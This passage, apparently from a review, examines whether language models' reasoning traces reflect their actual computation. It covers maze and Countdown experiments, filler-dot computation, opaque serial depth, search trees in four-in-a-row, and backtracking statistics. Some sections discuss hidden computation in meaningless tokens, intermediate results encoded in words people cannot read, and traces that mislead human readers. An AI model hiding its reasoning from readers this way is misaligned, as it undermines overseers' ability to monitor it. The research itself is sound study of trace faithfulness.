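DeepSeek reported no random-reward control for R1-Zero, so its counts of reflective words can't show that reward reinforced reflection because it improved results. Random amplification isn't an obvious explanation for the counts either, because "wait" was almost absent early in the run and a bias toward common behavior would normally make a rare word less frequent. That bias could still favor "wait" in contexts where the model was already likely to write it.

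A behavior can be useful even if reward didn't select it for its usefulness. Rewards decided by coin toss made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code, and the code helped it. How a behavior arose in training therefore doesn't show whether a model uses a particular check or subgoal.

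## Whether the meaning of the trace matters

If a model solves more problems when it writes a trace, the trace may help because it contains good reasoning, or for reasons that have little to do with what it says. Testing these explanations requires separating three questions.

One question is whether the trace is valid, meaning that every step obeys the rules of the task and follows from what came before. In the Countdown trace, "30 − 25 = 5" is valid and "30 − 25 = 6" would not be. Another question is whether the model uses a line the way a reader would expect. It could write "30 − 25 = 5" and then find its answer some other way. The third is whether a line helps only by giving the model more computation. The network runs once for every token, even if the token is a dot, and it can use the results when it processes later tokens.

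### Mazes with checkable traces

Traces in ordinary language are hard to check because the same sentence can often be read in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each maze was a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm explored it, and a correct path from start to goal.

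A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored from. It gives each one a score, f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps remaining, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3. A* takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and opens its free neighbors, and repeats this until it closes the goal. The trace has an entry for every cell A* opens or closes, giving the cell's coordinates, g and h.

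Because every entry has an exact meaning, the researchers could write a program that replays a model's trace and looks for errors, such as opening a wall, closing a cell that was not open, or giving a final path that differs from the one in the trace. A single error makes the trace invalid.

Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers came after a valid trace. Another, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, but only 81.1% of its correct answers came after a valid trace.

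The link weakened on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on loop-free mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, and 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes whose A* traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct answers had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. Longer traces allow more errors, but this explains only part of the fall in valid traces. A constant error rate per token that leaves 87.9% of traces valid at about 2,250 tokens would still leave 78% valid at 4,250.

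A correct path after an invalid trace doesn't show that the model ignored the trace, since one error among hundreds of entries may not affect the path. Better evidence comes from cases where the trace broke no rules but the model gave a different path. These made up 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses across five kinds of maze.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The team then trained new models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the A* trace from a different maze. If models benefit from traces by learning to carry out A*, the mismatch should sharply reduce their accuracy. The table shows each model's accuracy on new mazes of the kind it trained on, before and after further training with GRPO.

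| Training mazes | Training traces | Accuracy | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | not reported |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| No loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on mismatched traces learned to write mismatched traces, none of which were valid. A search of a different maze contains no information about the maze being solved, so the content of the traces can't explain the rise from 10.0% to 83.3%.

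Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency is what matters, because accuracy fell when they mismatched some of the training traces but recovered as the share of mismatched traces approached 100%. At least two other explanations are possible. The trace gives the model many extra tokens during which it can work on the maze internally. Even a trace from another maze can also teach an untrained network which coordinates are next to each other, which it would otherwise have to learn from the paths alone. Training a model with dots instead of traces would help to separate these explanations.

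GRPO raised accuracy without reliably improving the traces. Among models trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers with valid traces stayed at 97% to 98% for the loop-free model but fell from 81.1% to 43.4% for the random-wall model. The random-wall model wrote fewer malformed traces but more often closed cells that were not open. The share of its responses in which this was the first error rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. We would expect this increase if such errors seldom changed the path.

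### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces more selectively and used a much larger, pretrained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with faulty or altered traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

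| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Without sentences containing words like "wait" | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and that the content of individual steps matters little. The evidence about structure is strong. Training on shuffled steps left the model no better than before, and over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Training on steps from other problems left the model worse than it was without training, although each step was coherent and came from a correct solution.

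The evidence about content is weaker. Correct traces added only 9.6 points. Wrong answers reduced that gain by a third (3.2 points), and 70% random digits reduced it by nearly half (4.3 points).

Traces with many random digits can also still show a model which digits are correct. If a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces the original 70% of the time, the original still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each other digit only 7%. The model can learn that the correct digit is the most likely one, so it may write mostly correct arithmetic when solving new problems. When every digit is random, this signal disappears, which fits the collapse to 2.7%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from traces with faulty details, but it doesn't show that the model can reach right answers through faulty details in its own traces.

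### Dots in place of words

If extra computation is enough to improve answers, meaningless text should help too. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 report, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when they produced unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then found a task where filler worked. The model is given a list of multi-digit items and must determine whether the digits of any three items add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit items, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is near chance. With a row of dots before the answer, it was right every time.

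The dots can help because the network can use each one to process one pair of items. One layer adds the pair, and the next searches for a third item that brings the total to zero. At the final token, the network checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

This took special training, in which half of the examples contained dots and the other half contained the sums of all the pairs, written out so that no sum depended on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than answering at once. In eight of nine runs, worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach the model to use dots.

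Some recent models use filler without having been trained to. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models longer versions of questions such as "if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" and made them answer without written reasoning. Adding filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another large open model. For K2.5, a version of Kimi trained to reason, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. But Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, gained only a little on one task and nothing on addition problems.

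The researchers could also read intermediate values, such as y = 81 in the example above, from the activations at the dots. When they replaced those activations with ones from a different problem, the answer changed 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it became the answer to the other problem. So the model was using what it had computed there. A line that looks decorative could likewise be where the model computes something the line doesn't mention.

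Filler doesn't always help, even in training. Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama for Countdown with placeholder text, which gave it almost no advantage.

### What dots can't replace

Filler dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. At each token, the computation passes once through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. Work done at one dot can feed into the next dot only at a higher layer, so the number of layers limits the number of sequential steps, however many dots there are. When the model writes a result as a token, it re-enters at the bottom layer, and the model can use every layer for the next step.

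Suppose the task is to start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, taking the remainder after division by 101 each time. This gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54 and so on. Each number depends on the one before it. A model that writes down these numbers has to do only one squaring at a time, while a model that writes dots must compute the whole sequence within its layers or find a shortcut.

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Pfau and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the length of the input. By contrast, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes T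 steps can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that taking a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little to what transformers can solve. It also finds that with a polynomial number of steps, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

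*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this limit into a measure for real models called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that a version of this measure largely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. New designs that let a model pass rich internal states from one token to the next could greatly increase opaque serial depth.

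For a long enough serial problem, a standard transformer has to write intermediate results into its trace. A person may not be able to read them, since a model could use an unrelated word to stand for a number such as 97. The proofs also concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which may differ from what training produces.

### The dispute over calling traces thoughts

In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the maze study, argue that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They say that traces need not mean anything to a reader, and that nobody should rely on them as if they did. They don't deny that traces improve accuracy, or that some passages may mean what they appear to mean.

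Language models learn from human writing, so a trace will sound like human working whether or not its words serve the same function. The experiments with dots support this, because they show that a model can do useful computation while producing meaningless text.

The next premise is that a trace's validity is only loosely connected to the answer's correctness, and that meaningless traces can train a model as well as meaningful ones. This relies heavily on results from the small maze models. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and describe the results as largely consistent with the earlier ones. That description seems wrong, because correct traces beat mismatched ones on all five kinds of maze, while mismatched traces beat answers alone on only one, by half a percentage point. On loop-free mazes with long corridors, the model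 solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on mismatched traces and 78.2% after training on answers alone. On the three loop-free kinds, every correct answer from the model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace.

Pretraining doesn't always reverse the result. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones. This may depend on the task, since a model has less need for a trace when a question takes only a few steps.

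They also argue that rewarding correct answers does not encourage valid traces, since the reward does not depend on the trace's content. But the reward can still favor valid steps indirectly if they make correct answers more likely. The maze results fit this more limited claim, because validity stayed high under GRPO in one model and fell by nearly half in another.

Another premise is that the length of a trace does not measure effort. The rank correlation between the length of the loop-free model's traces and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Given 100 grids with no maze, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. These results are good reasons not to treat length as a measure of effort on unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence about problems a model can solve, because this model solved none of the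 random-wall mazes.

The practical premise, that traces can mislead readers, is the hardest to dispute. In an experiment by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when shown a trace or a summary of it. A trace could mislead readers in this way even if the model depended on every line of it.

As an alternative, they suggest thinking of a trace as text that the model learns to add to its own prompt because it raises the chance of success:

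P(correct answer, given task + added text) > P(correct answer, given task alone)

This allows for unreadable traces but doesn't rule out meaningful ones. "32 is 8 × 4" also raises the chance of solving the Countdown puzzle, probably because it is true and relevant. They add that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the answer, except that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The results on serial computation provide part of such a theory, since they show when intermediate results have to be in the text.

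Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* remain divided. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said traces improve results, but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it isn't useful. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said his company's model was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind its recent proof of a famous result in geometry. However, OpenAI had released a rewritten summary of that chain of thought. All those interviewed accepted that failures found in small open models may not occur in the strongest ones.

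The dispute is partly about words. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a program's main loop UNDERSTAND before showing that it understands anything. Quanta Magazine applies the phrase to "reasoning" and "chain of thought". It could equally apply to "backtracking" and "self-verification", which describe how a line of the trace looks before anyone has tested what it does.

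### How much meaning a model can do without

Correct details are the least necessary part of a trace's meaning, at least in training examples. Models still learned from traces with wrong answers and many wrong digits, though less than from correct traces.

Each mismatched trace in the maze experiments was still an orderly search, only of a different maze, so these experiments don't show that logical order is dispensable. Li and colleagues removed the order by shuffling steps that still concerned the right problem, and the whole benefit of training disappeared. When they used steps from other problems, which broke both the order and the connection to the problem, the model scored 12 points lower than before training.

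Whether a trace must refer to the problem depends on the model and the task. The small maze models succeeded with unrelated traces, and the models that used dots succeeded on problems their layers could handle. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from traces of the wrong maze. For serial problems too long for its layers, a standard transformer needs its intermediate results written in the text. When a model succeeds with a trace about another maze, any search for the path must happen inside the network, because the text contains no search of the maze being solved.

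## Reading traces as search trees

If a trace contains a search, a reader should be able to draw it as a tree, with the starting point at the root and a branch for each alternative. The tree shows how many alternatives the model considered, how far it followed each one and how often it repeated itself. Researchers can compare the tree with the model's final choice.

### From text to tree

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace in two layers. The tree layer holds partial solutions, each attached to the one it builds on. The jump layer records the order in which the model visits them and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. In the Countdown trace, one branch goes from the root (the four numbers) through 30 + 25 = 55 to 55 − 3 × 4 = 43. The model then backtracks to the root and follows a second branch through 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8 to 8 × 4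 = 32.

The team computes several measures from such a tree. Jump distance is the number of steps along the tree from the end of one attempt to the end of the next. Here it is 5, two steps up and three down. A long jump means the model tried something quite different, and a short one means it changed only the last steps. The success rate is the share of attempts that are correct, here one of two. A trace shows "forgetting" if the model repeats an earlier attempt.

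In lines 4 and 5, the model writes that 32 is 8 × 4 and makes reaching 8 a subgoal. A tree of partial solutions has no natural place for this plan, so it shows which partial solutions the model tried but not why it tried them.

Because traces are free text, a language model has to draw the trees. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew trees from traces on MATH-500 problems, and people who checked them judged about 80% correct.

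A step can also build on several earlier ones, which a tree can't show. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graph that links each sentence or clause to every earlier step it draws on. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on the links in 31 traces, and language models then annotated 1,260 more.

To measure influence inside the network, the team hid one step from the model and recorded how much the probabilities of a later step changed. They then compared this measure with the annotated links. For one model, QwQ-32B, it predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it. The links may still be correct, because hiding one step, like deleting one line, can miss its influence when other steps repeat the point.

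### Breadth, depth and backup

In a two-player game, a move is good only if it leaves the player in a good position after the opponent's best reply. A program can test this by scoring the positions at the ends of the tree and passing the scores back toward the root, which is called backup. Under the minimax rule, the program passes back the lowest score when it is the opponent's turn and the highest when it is the player's.

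Suppose a player considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

| Move | Score right after the move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

This tree has a breadth of 2, the number of first moves considered, and a depth of 2 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. A player who looks only at the position right after each move picks A. Minimax picks B, because the opponent can answer A with reply 1.

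A player could also give the replies partial weight, with a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

value = (1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × lowest score after a reply

This gives 5 − 9γ for A and 3 − γ for B, so the player switches from A to B once γ exceeds 0.25. At γ = 0 the player ignores the replies, and at γ = 1 the rule is pure minimax.

Researchers can test which rule a player follows by turning each rule's values into probabilities proportional to exp(value), as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, and seeing which rule better predicts the player's moves. Here the shallow rule gives A a probability of 88%, while minimax gives it 0.2%.

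### Four-in-a-row

Chen and colleagues applied this method to the four-in-a-row players whose traces they cut. The game is played on a 4-by-9 board, and a player may place a piece on any empty square. The team chose it partly because it is probably rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory. They had 27 models play 1,404 games against each other. Thirteen, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 traces from the other 14 (counting one model at two effort settings).

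GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves that the model had explicitly considered. On the 140 traces that a human annotator also transcribed, it matched the annotator's maximum depth in 98.6% of traces and the breadth in 87.9%. A program that simply collected the squares named in each trace overcounted the moves, because models also name squares while reading the board. It found 18.1 squares per trace, while the annotator marked only 6.3 moves.

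The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies. No model averaged more than 3.48, whereas earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for human players. This comparison is loose because the earlier researchers inferred people's trees from their moves, while Chen and colleagues counted what the models wrote, and a model may look ahead without writing it down.

Models that built larger trees tended to win more often. In an analysis that used both breadth and depth to predict win rates, breadth was significant (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). The analysis had only 14 data points, and breadth and depth rose together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from depth.

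GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high effort than at medium. The weights were the same at both settings, so the extra deliberation must have helped somehow. But higher effort lets the model write more of everything, including its reading of the board, so the gain may not come from the larger tree.

The team then tested which rule best predicted the moves of 13 models, leaving out one with too few usable trees. They scored positions by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in an open row, and fitted the weights separately for each model and rule. The shallow rule fitted better than minimax for every model. Where the two rules predicted different moves, only the shallow rule matched the model's move on 1,236 turns, and only minimax did on 512. When the team let γ vary, its fitted value was near zero for every model.

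In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with a more neutral way of scoring positions. The shallow rule still fitted better than minimax for all 13 models, and γ was zero for ten of them. For the other three, γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. In the example above, 0.44 is enough to switch the choice from A to B. The main text's claim that models ignore deeper positions "entirely" is therefore too strong for at least some models.

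The cutting experiments covered three models, and the table gives the range across them. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph of a trace by its branch and by the depth of the moves it mentioned, which let the team put back selected parts of a deleted branch.

| Text removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and largest rejected branch | 0.0% to 1.2% |
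| Final decision and chosen branch | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| As above, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| As above, with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also put back | 2.1% to 3.7% |

### Are the deeper lines really unused?

Text about the chosen move clearly affects the choice. Chen and colleagues also conclude that models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it, though the evidence for this is weaker.

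The restored paragraphs may already have contained the results of deeper analysis. A verdict such as "this square looks strong because they can't block both ends" mentions only the first move, so it would count as first-move text even if the model reached it by working through several replies. Restoring the analysis of those replies would then add little, because the verdict already reflects it.

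The models may also have recomputed what was missing. Even with the whole chosen branch removed, they picked the same move 40% to 68% of the time. They had at most 64 tokens to answer, too few to redo the analysis in writing, but they could have evaluated the board directly or chosen by elimination, since the rejected branches were still in the trace.

The comparison of rules may also be unfair to minimax, because the written trees are incomplete. Suppose a model analyzes the move it ends up playing most carefully and writes down a strong reply to it, but lists no replies to the other moves. Minimax then lowers the value of that move only and predicts the wrong move, even if the model correctly evaluated the move as worth playing despite the reply.

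The shallow rule also uses some information about later turns, because the score right after a move counts the opponent's open rows, which are threats to win. Models that gave the opponent's threats more weight relative to their own won more often.

A stronger test would be to rewrite a deep line so that the opponent's reply wins the game, then let the model continue. If it still played the same move, the deep line would have had no effect. The study also covers only one game, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may look further ahead.

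Even if the conclusion is right, these models are still searching, because they choose which move to play based on their evaluations of several. They don't search far beyond the first move.

### Missed branches and repeated attempts

In a puzzle without an opponent, a solver can succeed by covering the possibilities systematically. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines systematic exploration by three conditions. Every step must obey the rules of the problem, the exploration must reach a solution, and leaving out any step must lose a solution or a ruled-out dead end. One redundant attempt is enough to fail this standard.

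They use a simple model to show why missed branches matter. A solver explores a tree in which each choice has two branches, and m of the endpoints are solutions. At each choice, it keeps the branch it needs with probability q. If the tree is d choices deep, the chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

For a solver that misses the branch it needs 5% of the time (q = 0.95), this gives:

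| Depth | One solution | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 49% |

A careless solver can thus look nearly perfect on shallow problems with many solutions but fail on deep ones. The formula somewhat overestimates the chance of solving problems with several solutions, because it treats the solutions as independent. In a real tree, one missed branch near the root can cut off many solutions at once.

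Lu and colleagues found both missed branches and repeated states in real traces. In the 24 Game, which is Countdown with a target of 24, one model given 12, 13, 2 and 8 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). With the same numbers, another model went back and forth between two failed expressions 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

To measure coverage, the team asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, though coverage dropped later for larger models. Missed branches could explain the decline, but so could the length of the answer, since the task requires writing out every ordering and the three smallest models could produce at most 32,768 tokens.

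Zeng and colleagues found repeated attempts in all five reasoning models they examined. On the 24 Game, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, but the share of individual attempts that were correct was similar in both groups. The reasoning models did better because they made more attempts and jumped farther between them, although they also repeated themselves more. As in four-in-a-row, considering more alternatives was associated with success.

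Jump distance could also help pick out good answers. When the team sampled three traces per puzzle and kept the one with the longest average jumps, QwQ-32B solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 76% when they took the most common of the three answers. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the figures were 84% and 77%. Wide exploration suits this puzzle but isn't always best. During reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model trained on the 24 Game began making longer jumps, while a larger one trained on mathematics problems began making shorter ones and got more of its attempts right.

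Many mistakes in a trace do no harm, as we would expect if models abandon bad branches. Lee and colleagues followed the links from each wrong step in reasoning models' traces and found that 79.6% did not lead to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a correct one. The team also found 2,514 places where one assumption follows another as in a depth-first search, for example when a model works through the possible cases one at a time.

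It is hard to tell from a trace which part of the search is weak, because the same model proposes the next steps, judges them and chooses which one to pursue. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated the choice of which step to pursue. In their task, a hidden tree has rewards at a few of its endpoints. Each time the model visits a point, software reveals the branches leading from it and a rough estimate of its value, and the model only has to decide where to go next.

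Qwen3-8B found the best reward about as often as a program that chose randomly among unvisited points, and its thinking mode did worse. Standard search algorithms did better. The architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the team proved that a simplified 12-layer transformer can carry out such an algorithm exactly, and small transformers trained on the algorithms' choices nearly matched their results.

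The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on searches through a network of academic papers, where the model also had to judge how promising each paper was. The share of searches that reached the target rose from 26.2% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning helped about as much when an outside algorithm chose where to go, raising the share from 28.6% to 54.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better judgment of the papers rather than better choices of where to go, although Kim and colleagues present it as a gain in search ability.

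### Switching too soon

A model can also search badly by abandoning a promising approach too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used a language model to divide traces into "thoughts", each a stretch of work on one approach. For QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers contained on average 225% more tokens and 418% more switches between thoughts than correct ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that thoughts of under 100 tokens are more common in wrong answers.

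These comparisons don't show that switching causes failure, because both teams also found more switching on harder problems. A model may switch often because its attempts are failing. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned thought could have led to the correct answer. They judged that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one such thought.

The judges' mistakes make that figure less impressive. In a test on 90 thoughts, they wrongly approved 18% of the bad ones. If such errors are independent, the judges have a 1 − 0.82^10 = 86% chance of approving at least one thought in a trace with ten bad ones. They had also seen the correct answer, which may have made a vague start look promising.

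The team's underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after its first promising thought:

score = average over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first promising thought ÷ all tokens)

In one trace of 7,681 tokens, the first promising thought ended at token 411, which gives a score of 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.95. A wrong answer with no promising thought scores 0. The score depends on the same judges, so it can rise a lot if they mistakenly approve a bad early thought.

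Better evidence comes from making models switch between lines of reasoning less often. Wang and colleagues lowered the odds of words such as "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their usual value during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, but only from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The weaker model seems to have been abandoning some lines of reasoning too early, while R1 had less to gain.

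Penalizing certain words discourages good switches of approach along with bad ones. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, instead trained models to tell them apart. They identified switches at paragraph breaks by either a phrase such as "another way" or high uncertainty about the next token on both sides of the break. Uncertainty can reveal switches made without a stock phrase, as when a model stuck on a geometry problem turned to coordinates.

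For each thought before a switch, the team gave the model only the problem and that thought, and blocked words such as "wait" and "but" so it would continue to an answer. They counted the thought as promising if the answer was right, then trained the model to prefer this continuation to the original switch. This test is more direct than asking a judge, but a model that can solve the problem anyway might also answer correctly after a useless thought.

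Across four models and four benchmarks, the training cut the average number of tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. When Qwen3-8B was made to start from a wrong approach, it recovered 26.6% of the time after training, compared with 23.5% before, and used about a third fewer tokens. The model had evidently learned more than to avoid a few English words, because the training also shortened its work on Chinese exam problems by 58% and slightly raised its accuracy on them, although the training problems and the blocked words were in English.

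The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the originals, so the training may partly have taught the models to be brief. But when Peng and colleagues trained models only to imitate the short continuations, AIME accuracy fell slightly for Qwen3-8B and by about five points for a smaller model. The accuracy gains seem to depend on showing the model both options at the point where it switched. If so, some of the original switches were poor responses to how the current line of reasoning was going, and the models could learn to respond better.

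## Whether backtracking improves answers

Peng and colleagues' training results suggest that models sometimes backtrack at the wrong moment, but they don't show whether backtracking improves answers overall. In the largest comparison of traces with and without backtracking, traces with a change of approach reached the right answer far less often, but most of that difference comes from factors other than backtracking.

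### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models with GRPO: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and had each one attempt every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which are settings for how randomly the software picks tokens. The smallest model worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. The other two did only mathematics. Together they produced over a million traces.

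The team looked for "shifts", where a model switches approaches partway through a reasoning trace. A trace counted only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then changed its plan. About 6.3% of traces met both conditions.

An "aha" event, the team's formal version of R1-Zero's famous pause, has to meet three further conditions. They apply to one problem at one checkpoint:

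- every earlier checkpoint solved the problem in fewer than one attempt in eight;
- every earlier checkpoint shifted on it in fewer than one attempt in eight;
- at the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than traces overall, by more than 12.5 percentage points.

Such events hardly ever occurred. Even with looser thresholds, only 92 of 16,000 problem-checkpoint pairs in mathematics qualified at the highest temperature. But the definition almost guarantees that they will be rare. With eight attempts per problem, a single shift at an earlier checkpoint rules out that problem for the rest of training. A model that reflected occasionally from the start, as some base models do, could backtrack usefully throughout training without producing a single "aha" event.

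For the smallest model, traces with an ordinary shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. Differences between tasks explain most of this gap.

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

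About 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. If traces with and without shifts were equally accurate within each task, the mix of tasks alone would give 5.1% accuracy for traces with a shift and 16.2% for the rest. This difference accounts for 11.1 of the 13.9 points in the overall gap.

### Attempts at the same problem

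In mathematics, traces with a shift were still 18 points less accurate. Part of this gap exists because harder problems lead to more shifts, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also compared attempts at the same problem (problem fixed effects). The gap shrank to 8.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B it shrank from 38 points to 8.3, and for Llama from 18 to 5.3. In crosswords, where traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate, the same adjustment reduced the difference to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

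Eight points is a fairer figure than fourteen, but it still comes from comparing attempts that began differently. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 70 of them it starts well, never backtracks and succeeds 80% of the time. In the other 30 it starts badly. It backtracks in 10 of those and succeeds in 2, and it carries on in the other 20 and succeeds in 1. Attempts with backtracking succeed 20% of the time and all the others 63%, even though backtracking raises the chance of success after a bad start from 5% to 20%. A model that backtracked only when something had gone wrong would look bad in any comparison of this kind.

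The team's own prompting experiment suggests the opposite. They asked the model each question again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was half a point in crosswords and almost nothing in Rush Hour. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on a smaller set of mathematics attempts, but Llama lost 4.2.

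So reconsidering can help, at least for Qwen. It is less clear that the sentence itself caused the improvement, because the experiment had no control in which the model got a second pass with a neutral sentence. Three different wordings all helped most when the model's first answer had been uncertain, which suggests that the exact wording matters less than when the model reconsiders.

These models were also poorly suited to a search for insight. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35% and left it unable to solve Rush Hour. A limit of 750 tokens gave it little room to backtrack and recover. Its shifts also weren't entirely spontaneous, because the mathematics prompt told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt included the phrase "Wait, we need to reconsider".

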